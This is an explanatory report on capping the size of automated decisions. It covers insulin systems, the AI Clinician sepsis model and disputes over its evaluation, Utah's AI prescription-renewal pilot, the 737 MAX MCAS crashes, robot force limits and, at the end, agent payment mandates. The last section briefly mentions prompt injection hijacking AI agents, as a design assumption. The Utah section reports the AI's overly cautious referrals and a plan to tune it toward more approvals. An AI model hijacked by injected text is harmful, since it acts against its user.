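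Severe events remain hard to compare. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* (2025) discusses a trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged two to six. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the system and barely changed without it. The same proportion of children in each group had a severe low, two of the 68 using Control-IQ and one of the 34 not using it.

### A sepsis model with 25 doses

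Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right doses are uncertain, and the doses doctors give vary widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend both doses, each divided into five levels.

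| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | Fluid (milliliters per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | Over 0.45 | Over 530 |

The AI Clinician sets a dose by choosing one of 25 combinations of dose levels. It recommends the median recorded dose within each chosen level.

It learned from 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. The researchers summarized each patient's condition every four hours using 48 measurements and sorted these summaries into 750 states. They then counted how often each combination of doses led from one state to another. The value of giving combination a in state s is

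Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) · [R(s′) + 0.99 · V(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the share of recorded patients who moved to s′, and V is the value of continuing from there with the best doses. The reward R is 100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies and zero until then. The model recommends the combination with the highest value.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the recommendations on records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the model's treatment at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The model recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses were closest to the recommendations had the lowest death rate.

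### Judging a dose that nobody gave

These are estimates, because no patient received a dose on the model's advice. The method, called importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight and then averages the outcomes. The weight is

w = product over all steps of (model's probability of the dose given) / (doctors' probability of the dose given)

For this calculation, the researchers assumed that the model would choose its recommended combination 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24. If doctors chose the recommended combination 30% of the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time, a patient's weight in the estimate is multiplied by 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, at a step where they received the recommended doses, and by about 0.004 where they received the alternative. A single disagreement therefore makes a patient's weight almost 800 times smaller than agreement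 would have, and a typical patient's record has about 14 steps. As a result, the estimate depends mainly on the patients whose doctors agreed with the model at almost every step.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that such patients may be unusually healthy. In most of their runs, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher under the same method than the doctors' actual treatment. Doctors give no drugs mainly to patients who don't need them, and those patients tend to survive.

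Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this comparison is misleading because the no-drug policy is scored only on the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias dominated their estimate, the model would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. The reply shows that the AI Clinician does more than reproduce the no-drug policy. But they also conceded that a harmful policy can score highly under this method, so a high score is weak evidence that the model's doses are good.

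The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the model's recommendations has a similar weakness as evidence. Doctors see things that the records leave out, and they often give large doses because a patient is getting worse. Large gaps between the actual and recommended dose are therefore more likely in very sick patients. Researchers call this confounding, because the patient's condition affects both the treatment and the outcome. Testing the model on a second set of hospitals helps rule out quirks of the Boston data, but it doesn't remove confounding, since doctors everywhere treat sicker patients more aggressively.

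The estimated advantage also varied with how the researchers modeled the doctors' behavior. In 66.4% of the 500 versions they tried, the AI model's 95% interval was entirely above the doctors' interval.

### Why rare doses can look best

A model that picks the treatment with the highest score may favor treatments that only a few patients received. Suppose 200 patients in the same clinical state received a low dose and 160 survived, while six received a high dose and all survived. If survival scores 100, death scores −100, and the outcome follows immediately, the low dose averages 60 and the high dose averages 100. But if both doses really give an 80% chance of survival, all six patients on the high dose will survive 26% of the time. With ten such rarely used doses, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a perfect record.

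Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times. In their reply, they add that doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, following the recommendations would give every patient doses that at most one in 20 had received, an increase of at least twentyfold. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better of the recorded decisions, would spread its choices more widely.

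Other researchers later inspected the patient histories that a similar sepsis model predicted. They found that the model tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because of small samples, and predicted that some patients would leave the hospital while still on the drugs.

Jeter and colleagues also showed the doses that their own version of the model suggested for a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one selected patient proves little, and that Jeter's group had trained a different model on 5,366 patients who all received both drugs. That selection leaves out the decision whether to start a drug at all. These are fair objections to the example, but they don't address the problem of small samples.

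The reply also said that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". The 2018 paper had called for trials in which the model makes recommendations for current patients. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the team planned to test the system in UK hospitals.

### From dose to timing

Later sepsis models have used both finer and coarser actions. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaced the 25 combinations with continuous doses. It again found lower mortality when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, and suggested that following the model could improve survival. That inference has the same confounding problem, so it doesn't establish whether the recommended doses were good.

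Limiting a model to treatments that appear in the records prevents strange recommendations, but it also makes the model's choices look more like the doctors' than they otherwise would. According to *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), such a model can't recommend vasopressors in any state where no recorded patient received them.

OVISS, a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined when doctors should start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Its model chooses when to start the drug but does not set the dose. The Bottom Line, a website about critical care research, explains in its review *OVISS* that the researchers divided each hospital stay into one-hour periods. Each hour, the model received 14 measurements, including blood pressure and the current dose of noradrenaline, another vasopressor. The researchers validated the model on patients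 from three other datasets.

A yes-or-no decision needs much less data than a choice among 25 dose combinations. The AI Clinician's training records contained roughly 197,000 four-hour steps. Spread evenly over 750 patient states, that is about 10 examples of each dose combination per state, compared with about 131 of each option if the only choices were "start" and "wait". A model that decides only when to start vasopressin is therefore less likely to rate a treatment as good because a few patients happened to do well. It can still confuse cause and effect, because doctors may start vasopressin early in patients who are already in greater danger.

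OVISS also relied on past records, as does newer work. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and it evaluates its model against recorded treatment because it does not test on live patients.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects critical care physicians. They chose treatments for patient cases from a two-dimensional grid of options, each rated for quality by experts. The study separated the options into those the AI mentioned, those next to them on the grid and all others, so it could detect when advice moved a doctor to a neighboring treatment without being accepted outright. It measured decisions about cases, not whether patients live longer.

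### What makes a dose safer to delegate

The iLet sets its own insulin amounts, and it has been through a randomized trial in which it controlled treatment almost continuously. The AI Clinician, the sepsis model, chooses doses from a menu, yet its developers considered it far from ready, so the menu evidently did not make it safe to use. The exposure hypothesis explains part of the difference, because insulin systems limit how much harm an error can do, but it doesn't account for how quickly people can discover the error.

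An insulin system gets about 26,000 glucose readings per patient in 13 weeks. The AI Clinician learned from one outcome per patient, survival at 90 days, after about 14 dosing decisions, and the outcome alone doesn't show which decision mattered. But survival is what patients care about, while glucose is only a proxy for health. Fast feedback helps only if the quantity measured is closely tied to the patient's health, and agents in simulated glucose experiments have done badly by pursuing the wrong proxy. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival partly because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival later.

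For short periods, too little insulin is also safer than too much. A few hours of slightly high glucose usually do little harm, while a severe low can kill, so designers can make a system reduce insulin whenever it is uncertain. But a patient who goes too long without insulin will develop ketoacidosis, so most systems fall back to a programmed flow instead of zero. In sepsis, too much fluid can damage organs and too little can leave blood pressure dangerously low. A safe range would need both a cap and a floor, as in the refund model with an unknown direction of bias, but doctors don't know where to set them for each patient.

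The AI Clinician also has no separate limit on total fluid comparable to the maximum insulin on board, though it takes account of the patient's fluid balance. Its highest fluid level starts at 530 milliliters every four hours, so choosing that level for all 18 periods in three days would give a patient more than 9.5 liters.

Frequent feedback can correct the modest errors that caps miss. Suppose a system assumes that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 when it really lowers it by 60. To bring a reading of 200 down to 100 in one dose, it would give 2 units, and glucose would fall to 80. If it instead gives a third of the calculated dose each time and waits for the full effect before recalculating, glucose falls to 160, then to 136, then to about 122, and approaches 100 without going below it. Insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, so a system that doses every five minutes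 must also estimate how much earlier insulin has yet to act.

Feedback doesn't correct an error in the measurement itself. If the sensor always reads 40 mg/dL too high, the system will settle at a reading of 100 while the patient's glucose is really 60. Every dose could look ordinary and stay within every cap. The low-glucose suspension would not start, because it depends on the same sensor.

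## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal without dose changes

In January 2026, Utah began testing an AI system that decides whether to renew a patient's prescription but can't change the dose. An automated insulin system, by contrast, sets the dose of a drug that people have already chosen. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, supplies the renewal system. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products, oversees the pilot.

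### What the system may decide

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI system renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system may not write new prescriptions, renew controlled substances or change a patient's treatment. It must refer a case to a physician if the case is complex, raises a safety concern or falls outside medical guidelines. The Utah Department of Commerce describes similar limits on a related pilot run by Legion Health, whose AI cannot "adjust dosages".

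The system can therefore only renew the prescription or refer the case to a clinician, and the patient's last prescription sets the dose. The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the system refers the case to a clinician. Otherwise, it asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal.

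The comparison with pharmacy records is stricter than a cap, because it should catch doses that are too low as well as too high. It should also catch a misread label. But the agreement doesn't specify whether ordinary software or the AI model makes the comparison, so the check may not be a hard limit.

Patients can get only a limited number of renewals of each drug before they must see a clinician, in person or by video. This works as a cumulative cap, although the agreement sets it by the accepted standard of care for each drug and doesn't specify a number. The identity check keeps patients from using several accounts to get around the limit, which would be a form of splitting.

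### The drug list and the three phases

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and vitamins. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and the state removed several drugs they considered too risky.

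The state later removed two more drugs, flecainide and butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital is a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

The no-ceiling hypothesis relies on people inspecting the menu beforehand. Utah's reviewers inspected their list of drugs, but the later removals show that reviewers can miss problems the first time. They also can't tell from the list alone how dangerous a renewal is, because that depends on the patient as well as the drug.

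The original agreement reduced physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can enter phase 2, and the state must approve the move. Under the old rule, results mostly from blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 200 were harmful, there would be a 29% chance that a group's 250 cases included no harmful renewals. Physicians might also fail to recognize a harmful renewal.

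The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing the pilot beyond that requires a separate state decision. There appears to be no public record of an extension or a move to phase 2.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, without the number of cases. The table converts them to outcomes per 100 requests.

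| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| The first physician agreed | 66 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 2 |
| **The AI referred the case to a physician** | **28** |
| The physician agreed with the referral | 19 |
| The physician considered the referral too cautious | 9 |

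The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and 97% were approved by at least one physician. The second figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved. Second reviews of the approved cases would probably have produced some disagreements too.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. But agreement can also come from deference, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may simply approve what an AI recommends.

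The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that those who didn't agree at first wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A physician who agreed with the AI without recent tests could still have been wrong about the dose.

About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where Doctronic's system and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. These results are encouraging, but a physician had to authorize every renewal, so they don't show how safe the system would be alone. Outside testers got unsafe dose advice from Doctronic's public chatbot, which is not the system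 in the pilot.

The agreement may also give Doctronic an incentive to have its AI approve more requests. It tracks the AI's approval rate, patient satisfaction and renewal speed, and a system that approved more requests would probably do better on all three. The agreement doesn't say that Doctronic trains its AI on these measures, and the state maintains that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases. But Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after finding overly cautious referrals. Such tuning could also remove some of the 19 referrals per 100 requests that physicians considered correct. The state said it was in no rush to see overcaution reduced.

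A bias toward approving renewals would be hard to notice in any single case, because every renewal repeats a dose a clinician once chose. It could still be serious across thousands of patients.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill "to safely adjust doses", check for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Otherwise, the board said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

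The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stressed that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It also listed as safeguards that the system asks medical questions, must refer difficult cases, and may not change treatment.

The board was worried about patients whose dose ought to change. Physician review addresses that concern as long as the pilot stays in phase 1, but the ban on modifying treatment, which the state counted as a protection, does not. The state and the board later formed a joint working group.

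The dispute made national news in July. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, although a physician had to approve every renewal in phase 1. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

### Why an unchanged dose can become wrong

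In its May memorandum, the state concedes much of the board's point. It says the question in chronic disease is whether a treatment "remains appropriate at the current dose" as the patient's kidney function, blood pressure, mood or other illnesses change. Neither one Surescripts lookup nor one conversation with an AI reliably shows this. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. A doctor's record may also show test results, blood pressure over time, and notes that a specialist stopped a drug or changed its dose.

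For many drugs, the average amount in the blood is proportional to the daily dose divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. Suppose a patient takes 100 mg a day of a drug that only the kidneys remove, and kidney function has fallen by 40% since a doctor chose the dose. The average amount in the blood is then 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times what the doctor intended. A dose of 60 mg a day would restore the intended level.

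If the right dose is now 60 mg, a renewal at 100 mg would match the bottle and the pharmacy's records but be 40 mg too high. In the refund model's terms, fixing the action's size, a, doesn't keep the loss small if the right size, θ, changes. Renewing an unchanged dose is therefore a judgment about size, even though the system can't enter a different number. If 60 mg seems better, the system can only refer the patient.

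Keeping the dose fixed prevents some large errors. A system that can only repeat 100 mg can't prescribe 1,000 mg, whereas one that calculates doses might. But an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses can quickly correct a poor one, while a patient with a 90-day renewal may take the wrong dose for three months before the system checks again.

A pharmacist may catch an error that Doctronic's system misses. One pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the system can't. Pharmacists in the pilot can see which renewals came from an AI and can send any of them to a physician. But the doctor who chose the dose may never learn of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic updates the Surescripts record but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

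### When the alternative is no medicine

The state mainly defends the pilot by arguing that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Physicians covering for colleagues approve batches of requests without reviewing each one closely, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic's system may renew the same drug several times.

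Refusing to renew is also a decision about size, because the patient's dose may fall to zero. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing medicine, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Still, a system can't make patients safe merely by refusing more often, because a referral protects a patient only if a clinician sees them before the pills run out.

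For this reason the state decided not to recommend that Doctronic obtain every patient's health record before renewing a drug. It proposed that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. Those patients could still get a renewal based on pharmacy records and their own answers.

### Conditions for riskier drugs

For some drugs, the memorandum proposed stricter conditions.

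| Drugs | Before renewal | Physician visits |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting | Questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and medical procedures, with any "yes" going to a physician; current laboratory results on file | At about day 90, then a review twice a year |
| Corticosteroids such as prednisone | No automatic renewal of short courses with a falling dose | For long-term prednisone, at day 60 and then every three months |
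| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill | At day 90, to check blood pressure and electrolytes |

These conditions require recent evidence that the old dose is still suitable, or bring in a physician who can change it, but they don't let the AI adjust it. For example, the kidneys help clear apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a dose that was suitable can cause bleeding if kidney function worsens. The day-90 visit includes a kidney function check, and the first supply of a blood thinner would last only 30 days.

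The rule on short steroid courses addresses a different problem. The dose in these courses starts high and falls over several days, so renewing the same prescription would put the patient back on the starting dose.

The state argues against requiring health records on the grounds that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. The conditions fit poorly with this argument because they suggest that several drugs on the list still need laboratory tests. The memorandum mentions that a kidney test is relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, but proposes no special condition for it. It also singles out only one diuretic, chlorthalidone, although the list includes furosemide and torsemide, which can also disturb electrolytes.

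It is unclear how many of the conditions took effect. The state's presentation to the medical board mentions better health record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's answers to common questions describe only two contract changes, the new rule for entering phase 2 and the removal of butalbital and flecainide.

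## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits on an automatic control

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that could automatically push the plane's nose down. It did not use AI. During development, Boeing kept the type of action the same but roughly quadrupled its maximum size. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

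### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward and higher. They tended to push the nose up further when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. MCAS countered the upward push by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

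The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. At first MCAS could act only at high speed, in maneuvers that airline passengers rarely experience, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

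The larger angle was meant for low speeds. The force of the air on the tail varies roughly with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabilizer must move about four times as far for the same effect. A correction of 2.5 degrees was therefore not extreme in the conditions Boeing had in mind, but a faulty sensor could now trigger the full movement soon after an ordinary takeoff.

### A cap on each activation but not on the total

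The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the delivered version of MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Each response by the pilots therefore allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

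The table shows how far the stabilizer would end up from its starting position, ignoring its mechanical stops. In the last column, the pilots are assumed to undo 80% of each movement.

| Activations | 0.6° each, not countered | 2.5° each, not countered | 2.5° each, 80% undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 2.5° | 0.5° |
| 2 | 1.2° | 5.0° | 1.0° |
| 5 | 3.0° | 12.5° | 2.5° |
| 10 | 6.0° | 25.0° | 5.0° |

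Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two activations with no pilot response made the control column "too heavy" to move. By the table's arithmetic, if pilots undid 80% of each movement, the stabilizer would reach the same position after ten activations. With the original 0.6-degree maximum, it would have taken about 42. The smaller maximum would have delayed this, but it wouldn't have limited the total movement either.

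On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement but didn't fully undo the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain only partly undid MCAS's first nose-down movement. The crew then apparently cut off electric power to the stabilizer, which stopped MCAS but left the plane pitched toward the ground. About 32 seconds before impact, with the power apparently back on, someone briefly pressed the nose-up switch twice. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

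The result resembled splitting, though nobody had designed MCAS to get around its limit. The mechanical stops that US rules require on the stabilizer also set a hard limit on its total movement. But the stops must allow all the movement a plane needs to stay balanced at different speeds and loads, so they were far too loose to contain MCAS. Insulin systems address a similar problem by capping the insulin still active in the body.

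### One sensor and many warnings

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59 degrees. Comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault in both cases.

These sensors were known to fail. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging them on US planes. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an aviation engineer's analysis, counts 30 falsely high readings on various Boeing models over 18 years, none of which led to a significant incident until MCAS. The same bad reading became much more dangerous once an automatic function acted on it.

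The faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to signal a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they train for, and respond within seconds. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not these warnings. According to the NTSB, pilots on the two fatal flights, and on the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

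### A safety analysis built on the smaller movement

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, when the system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could make the plane harder to control or add to the crew's work. The next rating up, "hazardous", requires much stronger protection against failure.

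Boeing reassessed the control after raising its maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tested the larger movement in a simulator, engineers analyzed it, and Boeing kept the rating. But Boeing still assumed that pilots would rebalance the plane after every activation, which would make repeated activations no worse than one. This assumption mattered more as the maximum grew, because an incomplete correction left a larger error.

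A 2012 Boeing simulator test gave evidence against the assumption. One pilot took more than 10 seconds to shut off a runaway stabilizer and judged the result "catastrophic". On the accident flights, MCAS took 9 or 10 seconds to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. At that speed, a 0.6-degree movement would end in a little over two seconds, before most pilots could react. A pilot who reacted in four seconds could stop the 2.5-degree movement at about 1 degree. The larger maximum therefore made safety depend more on how quickly pilots reacted.

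In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against attempts to rebalance the plane, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the plane would be badly out of balance. The engineer didn't consider this a safety issue, and participants in a review meeting decided no redesign was necessary. Another engineer had wrongly told colleagues that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty.

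Boeing did rate an unwanted activation as hazardous in more extreme maneuvers, outside normal flight. Such a failure should happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing reasoned that planes spend only a thousandth of their time in those conditions, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Satcom Guru gives the declared failure rate of one sensor as one failure per 100,000 hours. That meets the relaxed target but is 100 times too high for the original one, so relaxing the target by a factor of a thousand helped a single-sensor design pass. An international team of regulators objected that this factor was meant for choosing flight tests, not for relaxing failure targets. The factor also does not apply to a fault that triggers MCAS in normal flight, as happened in both crashes.

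### What the regulator knew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the agency about the wider operating range of MCAS, and that FAA staff observed the new version in test flights. Courthouse News reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, flight-test staff knew of the change but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power.

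On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX, who approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

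The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 the company was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, and over the next two months the FAA let it approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. The agency first analyzed the system in detail itself in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

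*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, reports that MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" without consistent updates to the safety documents. Yet the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That process did too little to make them examine the enlarged function as a whole. A change in the size of an action can call for a new safety analysis even when the type of action stays the same, because the old analysis may be based on the old size.

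### How much of this was about size

The larger movement was one of several causes. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). They include maintenance and training problems as well as the design (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). On its previous flight, the same plane had the same sensor fault and the same version of MCAS, but it landed safely after the crew cut off power to the stabilizer.

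In a sense, MCAS also chose whether to act. In both crashes its first error was to act, because the nose was not too high and no movement was needed. The size and repetition of the movements then made that error hard to survive. A function that chose between "do nothing" and "move 2.5 degrees" would have failed in the same way, so the crashes aren't evidence that size is more dangerous to delegate than choice. They are evidence against a simple version of the capping hypothesis, because the software apparently kept to its limit on each activation and both planes still crashed.

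### The redesign

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with a version of MCAS that resembles the tanker's in several ways.

| | KC-46 tanker | MAX as first delivered | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, compared with each other |
| Activations | One | Repeated while the reading stays high | One each time the angle becomes too steep |
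| Size | Small enough to counter easily | Up to 2.5° each time | Never more than pilots can overcome with the control column |
| Pulling back on the column | Turns MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Is enough to control the plane |

If the two sensors on the redesigned MAX differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. The sensors differed by 20 degrees in one of the two crashes and 59 degrees in the other, well above that threshold. The other changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, or if some other fault triggers MCAS. The last limit is defined by what the pilots can still do, so it covers the total effect of MCAS however the software produces it.

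The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the agency's reviewers also asked for more analysis and test data on how MCAS interacted with the other stabilizer controls and with the spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Boeing's earlier assessment of MCAS had largely treated failures separately, and the company now had to show that it had covered combinations of them.

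### Force limits for robots that work beside people

Some industrial robots share a workspace with people and may touch them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for such robots in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, ISO added that material to its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2.

The 2016 limits on robot force vary by body part. When a robot presses or clamps someone, the force may reach 140 newtons on the chest, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but only 65 newtons on the face. The limit doubles for most parts of the body when the impact is brief and the person is free to move away. These limits apply to the force on a person's body, whereas the original cap on MCAS applied to how far the airplane's horizontal stabilizer moved.

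Pressure has its own limit because force alone doesn't account for contact area. A force of 140 newtons spread over 2 square centimeters gives 70 newtons per square centimeter, which is within the limit of 120 for the breastbone. The same force from a tool with a contact area of half a square centimeter gives 280, more than twice the limit.

Speed matters too. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness k, and m is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, an impact at speed v produces a peak force of

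F = v√(mk)

Doubling the speed doubles the force. A company that speeds up a robot or fits a narrower tool therefore needs to check the contact again, even if the robot still does the same job.

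## Spending limits and access permissions for software agents

Software agents can buy goods, read files and send messages on a person's behalf. Their owners can limit spending with a single number, much as brokers limit the value of an order. Access is harder to limit because reading a mailbox and deleting a file can't be measured in the same unit.

### What the user signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers version 0.2. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious text takes control of a language model, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker.

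AP2 records the user's permission in two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, limits what the agent may buy. The payment mandate limits how much the agent may pay and to whom. This mandate goes to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details or other means of payment.

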